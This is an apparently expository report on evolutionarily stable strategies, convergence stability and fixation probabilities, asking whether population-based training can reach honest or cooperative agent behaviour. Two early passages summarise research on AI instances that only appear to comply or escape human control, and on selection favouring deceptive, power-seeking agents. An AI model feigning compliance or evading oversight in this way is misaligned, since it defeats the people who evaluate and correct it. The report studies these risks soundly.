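# Can population-based training reach evolutionarily stable cooperative and honest strategies?

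## Stable strategies and training by selection: the background

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a way of behaving that persists because, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, any rare alternative does worse and dies out. The idea comes from biology, where Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs, and a mule deer buck will not attack an opponent that has turned away and exposed its side. Maynard Smith and Price showed that such restraint can benefit the individual animal, as long as it hits back when its opponent escalates. Biologists of the time had usually explained the restraint by its benefit to the species.

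A strategy is a rule for what to do in some interaction. As Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, it can spread by learning, copying or inheritance, so the argument doesn't depend on genes. Some AI developers train populations of agents by scoring them, copying those that score well and dropping the others. Because this training selects agents by score, we can apply the biologists' mathematics to it and ask whether it would ever bring a population to a cooperative or honest strategy, and whether that strategy would last.

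The *resident* is the strategy that nearly all the population uses, and a *mutant* is a rare alternative to it. *Fitness* determines which strategies get copied. It is the number of offspring in biology and a measured score in training.

### Why anyone would want a safe behaviour to be stable

Suppose a developer runs a thousand agents that trade with one another, and nearly all of them deal honestly. Further training occasionally produces one that cheats. If honesty is an ESS in this game, the cheat scores lower than the honest agents, is copied less often and disappears, even if nobody notices it.

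An alternative is to detect deviants and penalise them, but the penalty is hard to tune. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI instances that comply with human wishes, pursue their own ends, only appear to comply, or escape human control. Complying slows an instance's growth, and evaluators sometimes penalise a compliant instance by mistake. In the paper's worked example, a penalty of 0.1 is too weak, because self-directed instances grow at a relative rate of 0.910 and compliant ones at 0.891. With a penalty of 0.3, compliant instances grow faster, at 0.873 against 0.730. Above about 0.556, however, mistaken penalties slow compliant instances so much that those that only appear to comply grow faster than they do. This approach also assumes that humans can still evaluate the instances and enforce the penalty.

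Without intervention, selection may also work against cooperation and honesty. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among corporations and militaries will give rise to agents that deceive others and gain power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that competitive pressure can exist without selection pressure. Even if agents compete hard, no disposition spreads unless the competition changes them.

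*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models agents that each grow either hops or barley and must trade to brew beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in new farms. Sending beer to humans doesn't help the agent expand, so selfish agents outcompete those that are simply generous. However, Chassang proves that one kind of generous population is stable. Its members share with humans and refuse to trade with any agent that doesn't share or that trades with violators. A rare selfish mutant finds almost no trading partners, brews almost nothing and dies out. The proof assumes that agents can observe one another's principles before they trade, which may be hard to achieve in practice.

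"Safe" here refers only to cooperative or honest policies in a defined game with stated payoffs ("policy" is the machine-learning word for a strategy). An agent could be perfectly honest in one such game and dangerous everywhere else. A bad convention can also resist rare mutants for the same reasons a good one can. In the same farming model, Chassang proves that the entirely selfish population is stable too, because a mutant that shares expands more slowly than its neighbours, and a mutant that refuses selfish partners has almost nobody to trade with.

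### The definition

Write E(A, B) for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy A against an opponent who uses B. In the formulation of Maynard Smith and Price, a strategy S is an ESS if every other strategy T meets one of these conditions:

- strict condition: E(S, S) > E(T, S)
- tie-break condition: E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

The reason for this form becomes clear from the fitness of each type in a mixed population, a calculation that Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, spelled out. Let a small share ε of the population use T while everyone else uses S, and let pairs meet at random. Then:

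- fitness of S = (1 − ε) E(S, S) + ε E(S, T)
- fitness of T = (1 − ε) E(T, S) + ε E(T, T)

Since mutants are rare, both residents and mutants mostly meet residents. The terms multiplied by 1 − ε therefore determine which strategy does better, and comparing them gives the strict condition. Meetings with mutants matter only if those terms are equal, in which case S must do better against T than T does against itself.

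A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, is a weaker requirement than an ESS. It requires only that no player can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. For a strategy played against itself, this means E(S, S) ≥ E(T, S) for every T. Every ESS meets this condition, but the condition also allows ties. Selection does not remove a mutant that earns exactly what the residents earn, so its numbers can grow by chance until mutants regularly meet each other. This is why the definition of an ESS includes an extra condition for ties.

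The simulation in the 1973 paper shows that a population at a Nash equilibrium can still be displaced. Maynard Smith and Price let five fighting styles meet in 2,000 simulated contests per pairing. "Retaliator" fights by the rules unless attacked, while "Mouse" never fights dangerously and runs away if attacked. Both earn an average of 29.0 against Retaliators and 29.0 against Mice, because they behave identically when there is no aggressor. Retaliator is a Nash equilibrium among the five styles, since no other style does better against it, and Maynard Smith and Price counted it as an ESS on that ground. It narrowly fails their own formal definition, which comes later in the paper, because Mouse does equally well in both matchups and can drift in. A fifth style, "Prober-Retaliator", occasionally tries an attack to see whether the opponent will put up with it, and so profits from Mice. Once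 Mice exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators displace Retaliators as the main type.

### Two games worked through

Biologists later boiled the animal-conflict simulations down to a game with two strategies, Hawk and Dove. Li Richter and Lehtonen (2023), in *Half a century of evolutionary games*, give the payoffs in terms of the value v of a resource and the cost c of an escalated fight. Two Hawks fight and each gets (v − c)/2 on average. A Hawk takes the whole of v from a Dove, who leaves with nothing, and two Doves get v/2 each. With v = 2 and c = 4:

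| Payoff to the row player | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is stable, because a Dove in a population of Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1 from one another, and a Hawk in a population of Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1. The stable strategy is a mixture. A player who meets Hawk behaviour with probability h earns an average of 2 − 3h by playing Hawk and 1 − h by playing Dove, and these payoffs are equal at h = 1/2.

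The candidate is the strategy "play Hawk half the time". Every strategy earns the same 1/2 against it, so the strict condition fails for every mutant and stability depends on the tie-break. Take a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q. The resident's advantage in meetings with this mutant, E(S, T) − E(T, T), is (1 − 2q)²/2. This is positive unless q is 1/2, so the mixture is an ESS. The population can consist of individuals who randomise or of equal numbers of pure Hawks and pure Doves.

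The stable population also does poorly. Its members average a payoff of 1/2 per encounter, half of what they would get if all played Dove, because a quarter of their encounters are Hawk against Hawk.

The result is worse in the donation game, the simplest model of cooperation. Each of two players decides once whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3.

| Payoff to the row player | against Cooperate | against Defect |
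|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defection meets the strict condition, since a defector among defectors earns 0 and a lone cooperator earns −1. Cooperation fails, since a lone defector among cooperators earns 3 and the cooperators earn 2. Mixed strategies also fail, because a player who cooperates with probability x against a partner who cooperates with probability y earns 3y − x, so lowering x raises the payoff for any y. Defection is therefore the only ESS, although everyone earns 0 when all defect and would earn 2 if all cooperated. These payoffs have the order that defines the Prisoner's Dilemma, for which Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, derives the same conclusion.

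The one-shot donation game with random pairing has no cooperative ESS, so getting one requires changing the game. Repeated meetings can make one possible, and so can partner choice, which sustains cooperation in Chassang's farming model.

### From stability to motion

The definition so far is static: it compares payoffs at a single moment. To follow a population over time one needs a rule for how shares change. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the one that became standard, now known as the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is the average payoff to that strategy in the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff over everybody, then

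dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

A strategy's share xᵢ grows when the strategy earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If xᵢ is zero, its rate of change is also zero, so the equation changes the shares of strategies already present but never adds a new one.

For the Hawk–Dove game above, with h now the share of Hawks, the equation reduces to dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h). The share of Hawks rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above, so any population that contains both types moves to the even mixture. For the donation game, with k the share of cooperators, the equation becomes dk/dt = −k(1 − k), so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point. If they begin at 99% of the population, they fall to half after about 4.6 units of time and to 1% after another 4.6.

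The population goes to the ESS in both games, as it does more generally. In a game with finitely many strategies, an ESS attracts every population that starts close enough to it. Taylor and Jonker proved this for all but degenerate cases, and Hofbauer and Sigmund give the general theorem. The proof uses an equivalent definition of an ESS, in which the ESS earns more against any nearby population than that population earns on average against itself. This property can be used to construct a quantity that rises along every nearby path and is largest at the ESS, so the population moves towards the ESS.

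In the Hawk–Dove game the quantity is √(h(1 − h)), which peaks at h = 1/2. Its proportional growth rate is (1 − 2h)²/2, which is also the ESS's advantage over a mutant in the static test. The payoff comparison that makes the mixture resistant to invaders also moves the population toward it.

Which populations converge to an ESS depends on the game. If the ESS uses every available strategy, as the Hawk–Dove mixture does, every population that contains all the strategies converges to it. Otherwise, convergence is guaranteed only for populations that start close to the ESS. Maynard Smith had already noted that a game may have more than one ESS, in which case where the population ends up depends on its initial composition.

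The theorem's condition is sufficient for attraction but not necessary. Taylor and Jonker found a mixture of three strategies that attracts nearby populations without being an ESS. They also found that the theorem can fail when generations are discrete. In a game where three strategies beat one another in a circle, a population following the continuous equation spirals slowly in to an even mixture, which is an ESS. A population that updates once per generation can overshoot at each step and spiral outward instead.

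Overshoot is of some interest for machine learning, where updates always come in steps. A well-known family of learning rules, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight on each option and after every round scales it up or down according to how the option did. In the version that Avramopoulos (2016), in *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights*, studied, the update is

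new xᵢ = xᵢ (1 + α fᵢ) / (1 + α f̄)

where α is the step size. In the Hawk–Dove game with 10% Hawks and α = 0.1, a single step takes the share of Hawks to about 10.7%. Avramopoulos proved that an ESS attracts nearby states under this rule as well, provided one chooses the step size suitably; with a bad choice the process can become chaotic. The xᵢ here need not be shares of a population. They can equally be the probabilities with which one learner picks its options, so the result reaches beyond training methods that copy agents.

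This is encouraging because it suggests that we could train honest agents by designing a game in which honesty is an ESS, starting training near that strategy, and letting selection move the population towards it in small steps.

### Training by selection

Population-based training, in the broad sense, is a loop in which a developer runs several agents and scores each of them, often by playing them against one another. The scores determine which agents to copy, drop or keep as opponents. The developer or an automatic procedure then changes the agents by random perturbation, ordinary gradient learning or having a language model rewrite their code, and the scoring starts again.

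The term "population-based training" covers several methods. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), uses it for training an agent against a population of different policies, which generalises self-play, where the agent meets only copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes methods that keep a pool of earlier policies as training opponents, including league training, in which some agents are used only to find weaknesses in others. The term also covers evolutionary search over whole agents. *The View from Nowhere* (2026), for example, evolves variants of coding agents and uses the record of what worked across the population to decide how to modify each parent.

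Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the PBT algorithm in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Neural networks learn in parallel, and from time to time a weak one copies a strong one and perturbs its training settings. This report uses "PBT" only for this algorithm and "population-based training" for the broad family of methods. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that PBT has seen little use in the later stages of training such models. Their variant, with eight learners, beat eight independent runs with the same computing budget on all four sets of tasks they tried.

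In that experiment, each of the eight models was scored on puzzles, programming problems or simulated office tasks, and its score did not depend on how the other seven behaved. The models were under selection but were not playing a game with each other, so the concept of an ESS did not apply. It becomes relevant when an agent's score depends on what the rest of the population does, as in trading, bargaining, or sending messages that others may or may not believe.

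The recipe above looks promising for populations of that kind, but it can fail. In 1990 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak pointed out that a strategy may resist every invader even though selection, acting in small steps, never leads to it. Li Richter and Lehtonen write that the ESS criterion for such gradually varying traits "says nothing about getting there in the first place". We can use the criterion to tell whether a population of honest agents would stay honest, but training rarely begins with such a population. It begins with random networks, or with models that sometimes cooperate and sometimes deceive, and it is an open question whether they can reach a cooperative or honest ESS through scoring, copying and changing.

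## Why a strategy can resist invasion and still be unreachable

The ESS conditions compare payoffs in a population that already uses the strategy. Payoffs are different in a population that has not yet reached the ESS, and the most successful mutants there may be farther from the ESS than the residents are. When they are, selection moves the population away from the ESS, even though the ESS would resist invasion if everyone started with it.

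Nowak presented this conclusion in *An evolutionarily stable strategy may be inaccessible* (*Journal of Theoretical Biology*, 1990). In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman (2013) describe his example as a game with non-linear payoffs, where fitness does not change in proportion to the other strategies' shares of the population and evolution may fail to produce the ESS.

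The idea was older. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues, in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching* (1998), trace it to a 1981 paper by Eshel and Motro on mutual help among relatives and a 1983 paper by Eshel alone, followed by Taylor in 1989 and Christiansen in 1991. Takada and Kigami submitted *The dynamical attainability of ESS in evolutionary games* (1991) in November 1988, more than a year before Nowak's paper came out. They modelled games among any number of players, with small mutations and selection pushing each trait towards higher fitness. They found that evolution cannot always attain the ESS, but that it can always attain the Nash solution when two species have completely opposed interests.

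### The selection gradient

Suppose each agent's strategy is a single number, such as how much it contributes to a common pot, and nearly all agents have the same value x. Geritz and colleagues write sₓ(y) for the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant with the value y in that population. The mutant dies out if sₓ(y) is negative and can spread if it is positive, although chance may still eliminate it while it is rare. A mutant identical to the residents does as well as they do, so sₓ(x) = 0 for every x. When a developer copies agents according to their scores, the natural counterpart of sₓ(y) is the mutant's average score minus the residents' average score.

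When mutations are small, all that matters is the slope of sₓ(y) at the point where mutant and resident coincide. This slope is the *selection gradient*:

D(x) = ∂sₓ(y)/∂y, taken at y = x

If the gradient is positive, mutants slightly above x can invade and replace the residents, and if it is negative, mutants slightly below x can. The population therefore moves step by step in the direction of the gradient until it nears a value where the gradient is zero, which Geritz and colleagues call a *singular strategy*. Any ESS inside the range of possible values must be singular, because otherwise mutants on one side of it could invade.

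In the standard approximation, the speed of this movement is proportional to the gradient, the mutation rate, the population size and the variance of the mutations (Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues, 2001, *Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games*). The last three are never negative, so for a single trait they affect the speed of evolution but not its direction.

### Two numbers and four properties

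What happens near a singular strategy x* depends on two second derivatives, both taken at x = y = x*:

a = ∂²sₓ(y)/∂x²

b = ∂²sₓ(y)/∂y²

The number b describes how a mutant's fitness curves as the mutant varies and the population stays at x*. The number a describes how the fitness of a mutant at x* curves as the population around it varies. Write p = x − x* for the residents' distance from the singular strategy and q = y − x* for the mutant's. Expanding sₓ(y) to second order, and using the fact that it must be zero whenever p = q, gives

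sₓ(y) ≈ ½ (q − p)(bq − ap)

The conditions that Geritz and colleagues list all follow by substitution.

- To test for an ESS, put the residents at x*, so that p = 0. The mutant's fitness is ½bq², which is negative for every nearby mutant if b < 0.
- To find which way a nearby population moves, take the slope at q = p, which is −½(a − b)p. It points back towards x* if a − b > 0, and x* is then *convergence stable*.
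- To see whether x* can spread when rare, put the mutant there, so that q = 0. Its fitness is ½ap², which is positive if a > 0.
- To see whether two strategies at equal distances on opposite sides of x* can coexist, put q = −p. Each one's fitness in a population of the other is (a + b)p². If a + b > 0, each can invade the other and neither can eliminate the other.

The first two conditions differ because the ESS test holds the population's strategy fixed and varies only the mutant's. When evolution proceeds in small steps, mutants that spread shift the population's strategy, which changes the payoffs that later mutants face.

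An unreachable ESS has b < 0, because it is an ESS, and a − b < 0, because nearby populations move away from it. Therefore a < b < 0. Because a is negative, a single mutant that lands exactly on the ESS will die out in a nearby population, even if it got there by one large mutation. Meszéna and colleagues state the equivalent result that an ESS that can invade its neighbours must be convergence stable. They call the unreachable case a "Garden of Eden".

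### Reading an invasibility plot

Biologists often draw sₓ(y) as a *pairwise invasibility plot*. The horizontal axis gives the resident's strategy, the vertical axis gives the mutant's, and a plus or minus marks the sign of the mutant's fitness. The mutants that can invade a given population are those in the plus regions along the vertical line through the resident's strategy.

Mutant fitness is zero along the diagonal, where mutant and resident are the same. The population evolves towards higher values where fitness is positive just above the diagonal, and towards lower values where it is positive just below. A singular strategy lies where a second line of zero fitness crosses the diagonal. It is an ESS if fitness is negative everywhere else on the vertical line through it, and it can spread when rare if fitness is positive everywhere else on the horizontal line through it. It is convergence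 stable if fitness is positive just above the diagonal to its left and just below the diagonal to its right.

Leaving aside borderline cases, there are eight possible arrangements near a singular strategy, because a and b can each be positive or negative, and either can be larger in absolute value.

| Signs of a and b | Larger in size | ESS | Convergence stable | Spreads when rare | Opposite neighbours coexist | Result |
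|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > 0, b < 0 | a | yes | yes | yes | yes | population settles, perhaps after passing through mixtures |
| a > 0, b < 0 | b | yes | yes | yes | no | population settles |
| a < 0, b < 0 | b | yes | yes | no | no | population approaches in ever smaller steps |
| a < 0, b < 0 | a | yes | no | no | no | **unreachable ESS** |
| a < 0, b > 0 | a | no | no | no | no | population moves away |
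| a < 0, b > 0 | b | no | no | no | yes | population moves away |
| a > 0, b > 0 | b | no | no | yes | yes | population moves away |
| a > 0, b > 0 | a | no | yes | yes | yes | population arrives, then splits |

*Evolutionary game theory* (Apaloo, Brown and Vincent, 2009) compares three properties a strategy can have: being an ESS, being convergence stable and being able to spread when rare. Its table contains only six of the eight combinations, because an ESS that can spread when rare must also be convergence stable, and a convergence-stable strategy must have at least one of the other two properties. The table doesn't show how common each combination is, since that depends on the games agents play.

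The last arrangement is the opposite of an unreachable ESS. The population reaches the singular strategy from far away, but mutants on both sides of it then have an advantage. The population splits into two types that grow steadily more different, which Geritz and colleagues call evolutionary branching.

Researchers currently use both kinds of test. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) models how players' sensitivity to payoffs evolves, meaning how reliably they switch to the option with the higher payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this sensitivity often rose without limit. In many games with the payoff order of Hawk–Dove, it settled at a finite value, because erratic learners could nudge more responsive partners into the outcome that favoured the erratic learners. In some stag-hunt games, where cooperating gives the highest payoff if the partner also cooperates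 and the lowest if the partner doesn't, the population branched into groups with different sensitivities.

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages and models how much people contribute, up to 12. The model has at most one singular contribution. It is always convergence stable, but a separate inequality determines whether it is also an ESS. If the inequality fails, contributors may split into two types.

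### An honest population that small steps never reach

The following invented game has an unreachable ESS for some values of one parameter. Agents report to one another, and each has a level of dishonesty between 0 and 1. An agent with dishonesty u, in a population where everyone else has dishonesty v, earns

kuv − u² − 4v

The first term is the gain from dishonesty, which for positive k is larger when others are dishonest too. For example, if everyone exaggerates, an agent that reports plainly may look worse than it is. The second term is what an agent loses by having to keep its own false accounts consistent. The third is the harm from other agents' dishonesty.

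A resident earns kv² − v² − 4v. Subtracting this from the mutant's payoff leaves

sᵥ(u) = (u − v)((k − 1)v − u)

In a fully honest population, v is 0 and the mutant's fitness is −u². Every dishonest mutant does worse than the honest residents, so full honesty is an ESS for any k.

The second derivatives at full honesty are b = −2 and a = 2 − 2k, and the selection gradient is (k − 2)v. Full honesty is therefore convergence stable only if k is below 2, and a single fully honest mutant can invade a nearby population only if k is below 1. The outcomes for three values of k are as follows.

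| k | Mutants that can invade a population with dishonesty v | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all that are more honest, including fully honest ones | towards honesty |
| 1.5 | those between v/2 and v | towards honesty, in ever smaller steps |
| 3 | those between v and 2v, up to the maximum of 1 | towards full dishonesty |

Full honesty is at the end of the strategy range, and Meszéna and colleagues exclude such end points because the gradient there need not be zero. In this game the gradient at full honesty is zero and the formula for sᵥ(u) is exact, so the conditions hold for populations that are less than fully honest.

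When k = 3 and the population has dishonesty 0.1, residents earn −0.38, a fully honest mutant earns −0.40, and a mutant with dishonesty 0.15 earns −0.3775. Scoring these agents and copying the best would spread the more dishonest mutant, even though honesty is an ESS of this game.

If the population repeatedly moves by half the selection gradient, which is v when k = 3, each step multiplies dishonesty by 1.5. Starting from 0.01, dishonesty passes 0.86 at the eleventh step and reaches the maximum of 1 at the twelfth. Every step but the last, which is cut short at the maximum, lands on the mutant with the largest advantage over the current residents. Once that mutant has replaced them, the old residents cannot invade. When the population reaches full dishonesty, it stays there, because full dishonesty is also an ESS.

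Each agent in a uniform population with dishonesty v earns 2v² − 4v, so payoffs fall from about −0.04 at the start of the path to −2 at the end. A fully honest population would earn 0. The 4v term accounts for the whole decline but does not affect the path, because a mutant and the residents suffer the same harm from the dishonesty around them, and the term cancels out of the difference between their payoffs. Raising the coefficient from 4 to 40 would lower the final payoff from −2 to −38 and leave each of the twelve steps unchanged.

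With k = 1.5, the same procedure makes the population more honest. Each step multiplies dishonesty by 0.75, so a population that starts at 0.5 is below 0.01 after 14 steps. But a developer who tested a single fully honest agent would see it fail. When the residents' dishonesty is 0.1, the fully honest agent earns −0.40 and the residents earn −0.395, while a mutant that is only somewhat more honest than the residents, at 0.075, earns about −0.3944 and spreads. A fully honest agent's failure in a dishonest population is therefore poor evidence that training can't reach honesty, and a dishonest agent's failure in an honest population is poor evidence that it will.

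### What the result does not cover

This does not contradict the earlier theorem that an ESS of a game with finitely many strategies attracts every population that starts close enough, because "close" has a different meaning in that theorem.

In the game with k = 3, two populations can have the same average dishonesty and evolve in opposite directions. In one, 99% of agents are fully honest and 1% are fully dishonest. In the other, every agent has dishonesty 0.01. In the mixed population, honest agents earn −0.04 and dishonest ones earn −1.01, so the dishonest ones soon disappear. The uniform population has no fully honest agents to spread, and small mutations lead to more dishonesty. The theorem concerns populations like the first, where most members already use the ESS and a few do something else, while convergence stability concerns populations like the second, where every member deviates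 slightly from the ESS.

The difference matters because training can produce either kind of deviation. Copying with an occasional drastic mutation produces something like the mixed population, while copying from one imperfect ancestor produces something like the uniform one.

This problem does not appear in the standard textbook games. In Hawk–Dove, let x be the residents' probability of playing Hawk and y the mutant's. With the payoffs used earlier, sₓ(y) = (y − x)(1 − 2x), which gives b = 0 and a = 4 at the even mixture. Since a − b is positive, the mixture is convergence stable. Meszéna and colleagues show that an ESS is convergence stable in every game where payoffs are linear in the probabilities, provided the ESS uses all the available options. Linearity makes b zero, so whether a strategy is an ESS depends on the tie-break condition, which is the same as the ability to invade neighbours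 and therefore implies convergence stability.

An ESS also can't be unreachable if an agent's score does not depend on the other agents. Fitness is then W(y) − W(x) for some fixed score W, which makes a equal to −b, and the strategy with the highest score is an ESS, attracts nearby strategies and can invade them. Training can still get stuck at a local peak. An ESS can be unreachable only if the score depends on what others do and also curves as an agent changes its own strategy. Games in which agents choose an amount, such as how much to contribute or how far to exaggerate, easily meet both conditions.

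Geritz and colleagues assume that offspring copy their parent exactly apart from mutations, that mutations are small, and that they are rare enough for the population to settle before the next one arrives. Their predictions still held in simulations where new mutants often arrived before the population had settled, and were fairly robust to larger mutations. The analysis above also assumes that a strategy is a single number. When a strategy has many parameters, as a neural network normally does, correlations between mutations in different parameters can change the direction of evolution as well as its speed. A large enough group of honest agents may also succeed near an unreachable ESS where a lone honest mutant fails.

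A stable mixture of strategies can be unreachable too. Geritz and colleagues model organisms that live in three kinds of habitat, each with its own best trait value. Let d be the distance between neighbouring optima and σ the width of the range of traits that does well in a habitat. When d/σ is below about 1.22, evolution produces one generalist. Above that, the generalist splits into two types. Once d/σ reaches 1.93, a mixture of three specialists, one for each habitat, is possible and can resist invasion. But between 1.93 and 2.10, a population that starts with one or two types and evolves by small steps stops at two. It can reach the mixture of three only above 2.10, where the mixture of two becomes unstable.

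### Does convergence stability repair the method?

In *The Limits of ESS Methodology* (2010), Huttegger and Zollman make a broader criticism of evolutionary game theory. They accept the ESS as a mathematical concept but object to the habit of describing a behaviour as a game, finding the ESS, and treating it as the outcome that evolution will produce. Their examples are games with finitely many strategies, so the theorem applies and every ESS attracts populations that start close to it, but most populations in these games may not start that close.

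One example comes from the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a message, and a receiver sees only the message and chooses an act. Both gain if the act suits the state, so neither has a reason to deceive the other. Every ESS of this game is a perfect signalling system, and some biologists concluded that we should expect honest signalling when interests coincide.

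In a signalling game with two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, almost every starting population evolves perfect signalling. If one state is nine times as likely as the other, many populations end up without communication. A receiver that ignores messages and always prepares for the common state is right 90% of the time, so it has little to gain from listening to senders whose messages are still unreliable. With three equally likely states, about 5% of starting populations in numerical simulations got stuck with a code that did not distinguish all the states. These outcomes are not evolutionarily stable, since some mutants do as well as the residents, but populations can still stay near them.

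The second example, Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, has conflicting interests. A child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can send a costly signal, after which its parent decides whether to give up a resource. Let c be the cost of the signal, d the parent's loss from giving, and r the degree of relatedness, which determines how much each counts the other's welfare as its own. Honest signalling is possible only if

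gain to a needy child ≥ c + rd ≥ gain to a healthy child

Suppose a needy child gains 0.9 from the resource, a healthy child gains 0.5, the parent loses 0.4 by giving it up, and their relatedness r is one half. If signalling reduces the child's payoff by between 0.3 and 0.7, the signal is worth sending only when the child is needy, so the child stays honest. If the child lost nothing by signalling, a healthy child would signal too.

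With a suitable signal cost, honest signalling is the only ESS of the game, and biologists took this as an explanation of why animals signal honestly. But when Huttegger and Zollman followed the population over time, honest signalling was less likely to evolve than outcomes in which the signal carries no information. In some of the cases they studied, fewer than 20% of random starting populations reached honest signalling. If parents ignore the signal, a child gains nothing by sending it, and if no child sends it, parents have nothing to respond to. The cost that keeps honest signalling stable also makes it harder to establish. Huttegger and Zollman conclude that the model explains why honest signals last but raises a new puzzle about how they arose.

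A defender of the ESS can reply that theorists can already fix this by also checking for convergence stability, and by no longer calling an ESS an expected outcome if it fails that check. Huttegger and Zollman discuss the literature on convergence stability and agree that it captures part of what the static definition leaves out. The check does work for the dishonesty game, where the sign of k − 2 determines whether a nearly honest population will become honest.

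Checking convergence stability helps much less with the Sidney game, because it is a local property and honest signalling already attracts the populations near it. The size of its basin of attraction, meaning the set of starting populations that end up at honest signalling, is what matters there, and it can't be determined from derivatives at the ESS. Huttegger and Zollman also suspect that static tests will have difficulty with uninformative outcomes of the kind found in both signalling games. These outcomes often form connected families of equilibria, and a population can drift along such a family without selection stopping it.

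Huttegger and Zollman consider equilibrium analysis indispensable for a first understanding of a game, and recommend only that researchers add an explicit model of how the population changes. Such a model requires further assumptions. For example, the 20% figure is a share of randomly chosen starting populations, so it is the probability of honest signalling only if the process starts at random.

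## Thresholds, chance and repeated games

Populations in the Sidney game often fail to reach honest signalling because they start too far from it, which is a different problem from Nowak's. When only two strategies compete, one number, the *invasion threshold*, defines how close they must start. It is the share of the population a strategy must hold before selection favours it.

The standard example is tit-for-tat. An agent that uses it cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. Suppose pairs of agents play the donation game repeatedly, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 as before, and every agent either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. The match ends at random after n rounds on average. (If agents knew which round was the last they could safely defect in it, then in the one before, and so on back to the start.) The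 total payoffs are:

| Payoff to the row player | against tit-for-tat | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2n | −1 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 |

A defector exploits a tit-for-tat agent in the first round and gets nothing from it afterwards. If the number of rounds, n, is above 1.5, each strategy is an ESS against the other. When a share x of a large population plays tit-for-tat, those agents earn 2nx − (1 − x) on average and defectors earn 3x. These payoffs are equal when x = 1/(2n − 2), which is 1/18 for a ten-round game and 1/2 for a two-round game.

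In a small population the threshold is slightly higher, because agents do not play themselves and so each tit-for-tat agent has one fewer tit-for-tat partner. In a population of 40 playing ten-round games, if three agents play tit-for-tat, each earns 3 points from its 39 matches while each defector earns 9. With four, the totals are 24 and 12, so tit-for-tat needs four agents to outscore defectors. In the two-round game the strategies tie at 22 tit-for-tat agents, so tit-for-tat needs 23.

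Below the threshold, selection removes tit-for-tat even though a population of tit-for-tat agents would resist defectors.

### What one lucky agent can do

Under the replicator equation, a strategy that starts below its threshold always dies out. Real populations are finite, and an agent that scores poorly may still be copied a few times by luck. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues calculated how much this luck matters in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004). At each step of their model, one agent is chosen to be copied, with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. Fitness is 1 − w + w × (average payoff), where w is the strength of selection. At w = 0, only chance determines which agents are copied.

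The *fixation probability* ρ is the chance that a single mutant's descendants eventually take over the whole population. Let rᵢ be a defector's fitness divided by a tit-for-tat agent's fitness when i agents play tit-for-tat. For one tit-for-tat agent among 39 defectors,

ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r₃₉)

A neutral mutant, which has no effect on anybody's payoff, has every rᵢ equal to 1, so it takes over with probability 1/40, or 2.5%. The benchmark for a population of size N is 1/N. Selection favours tit-for-tat replacing defectors if ρ is above 1/N and opposes it if ρ is below.

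With w = 0.1, the formula gives these results for the two games:

| | 2 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in a large population | 1/2 | 1/18 |
| Tit-for-tat agents needed among 40 | 23 | 4 |
| Chance that one tit-for-tat agent takes over | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| Chance that one defector takes over a tit-for-tat population | 1.7% | below one in a billion |

In the ten-round game, a lone tit-for-tat agent earns less than the defectors around it but still takes over the population more than three times as often as a neutral mutant would. If such mutants arrive one at a time, it takes about eleven attempts on average for one to take over, compared with about 108 in the two-round game.

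The usual definition of an ESS does not account for this, so Nowak and colleagues proposed another for finite populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable in a population of size N if two conditions hold for every mutant strategy: a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents, and its fixation probability is below 1/N. Against tit-for-tat mutants, defection meets both conditions in the two-round game but only the first in the ten-round game.

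Weak selection allows a shortcut for telling the two cases apart. For small w, 1/ρ is roughly N minus w times a weighted sum of tit-for-tat's payoff leads, where the lead with i tit-for-tat agents present has weight N − i. The early stages count most because a mutant line that dies out early never reaches the later ones. Each extra tit-for-tat agent changes the lead by the same amount, so the sum has the same sign as the lead at the weighted average stage. That stage is (N + 1)/3 tit-for-tat agents, or about 13.7 in a population of 40. Tit-for-tat pulls ahead after 3.3 agents in the ten-round game and after 22 in the two-round game, so ρ is above 1/N in the first and below it in the second.

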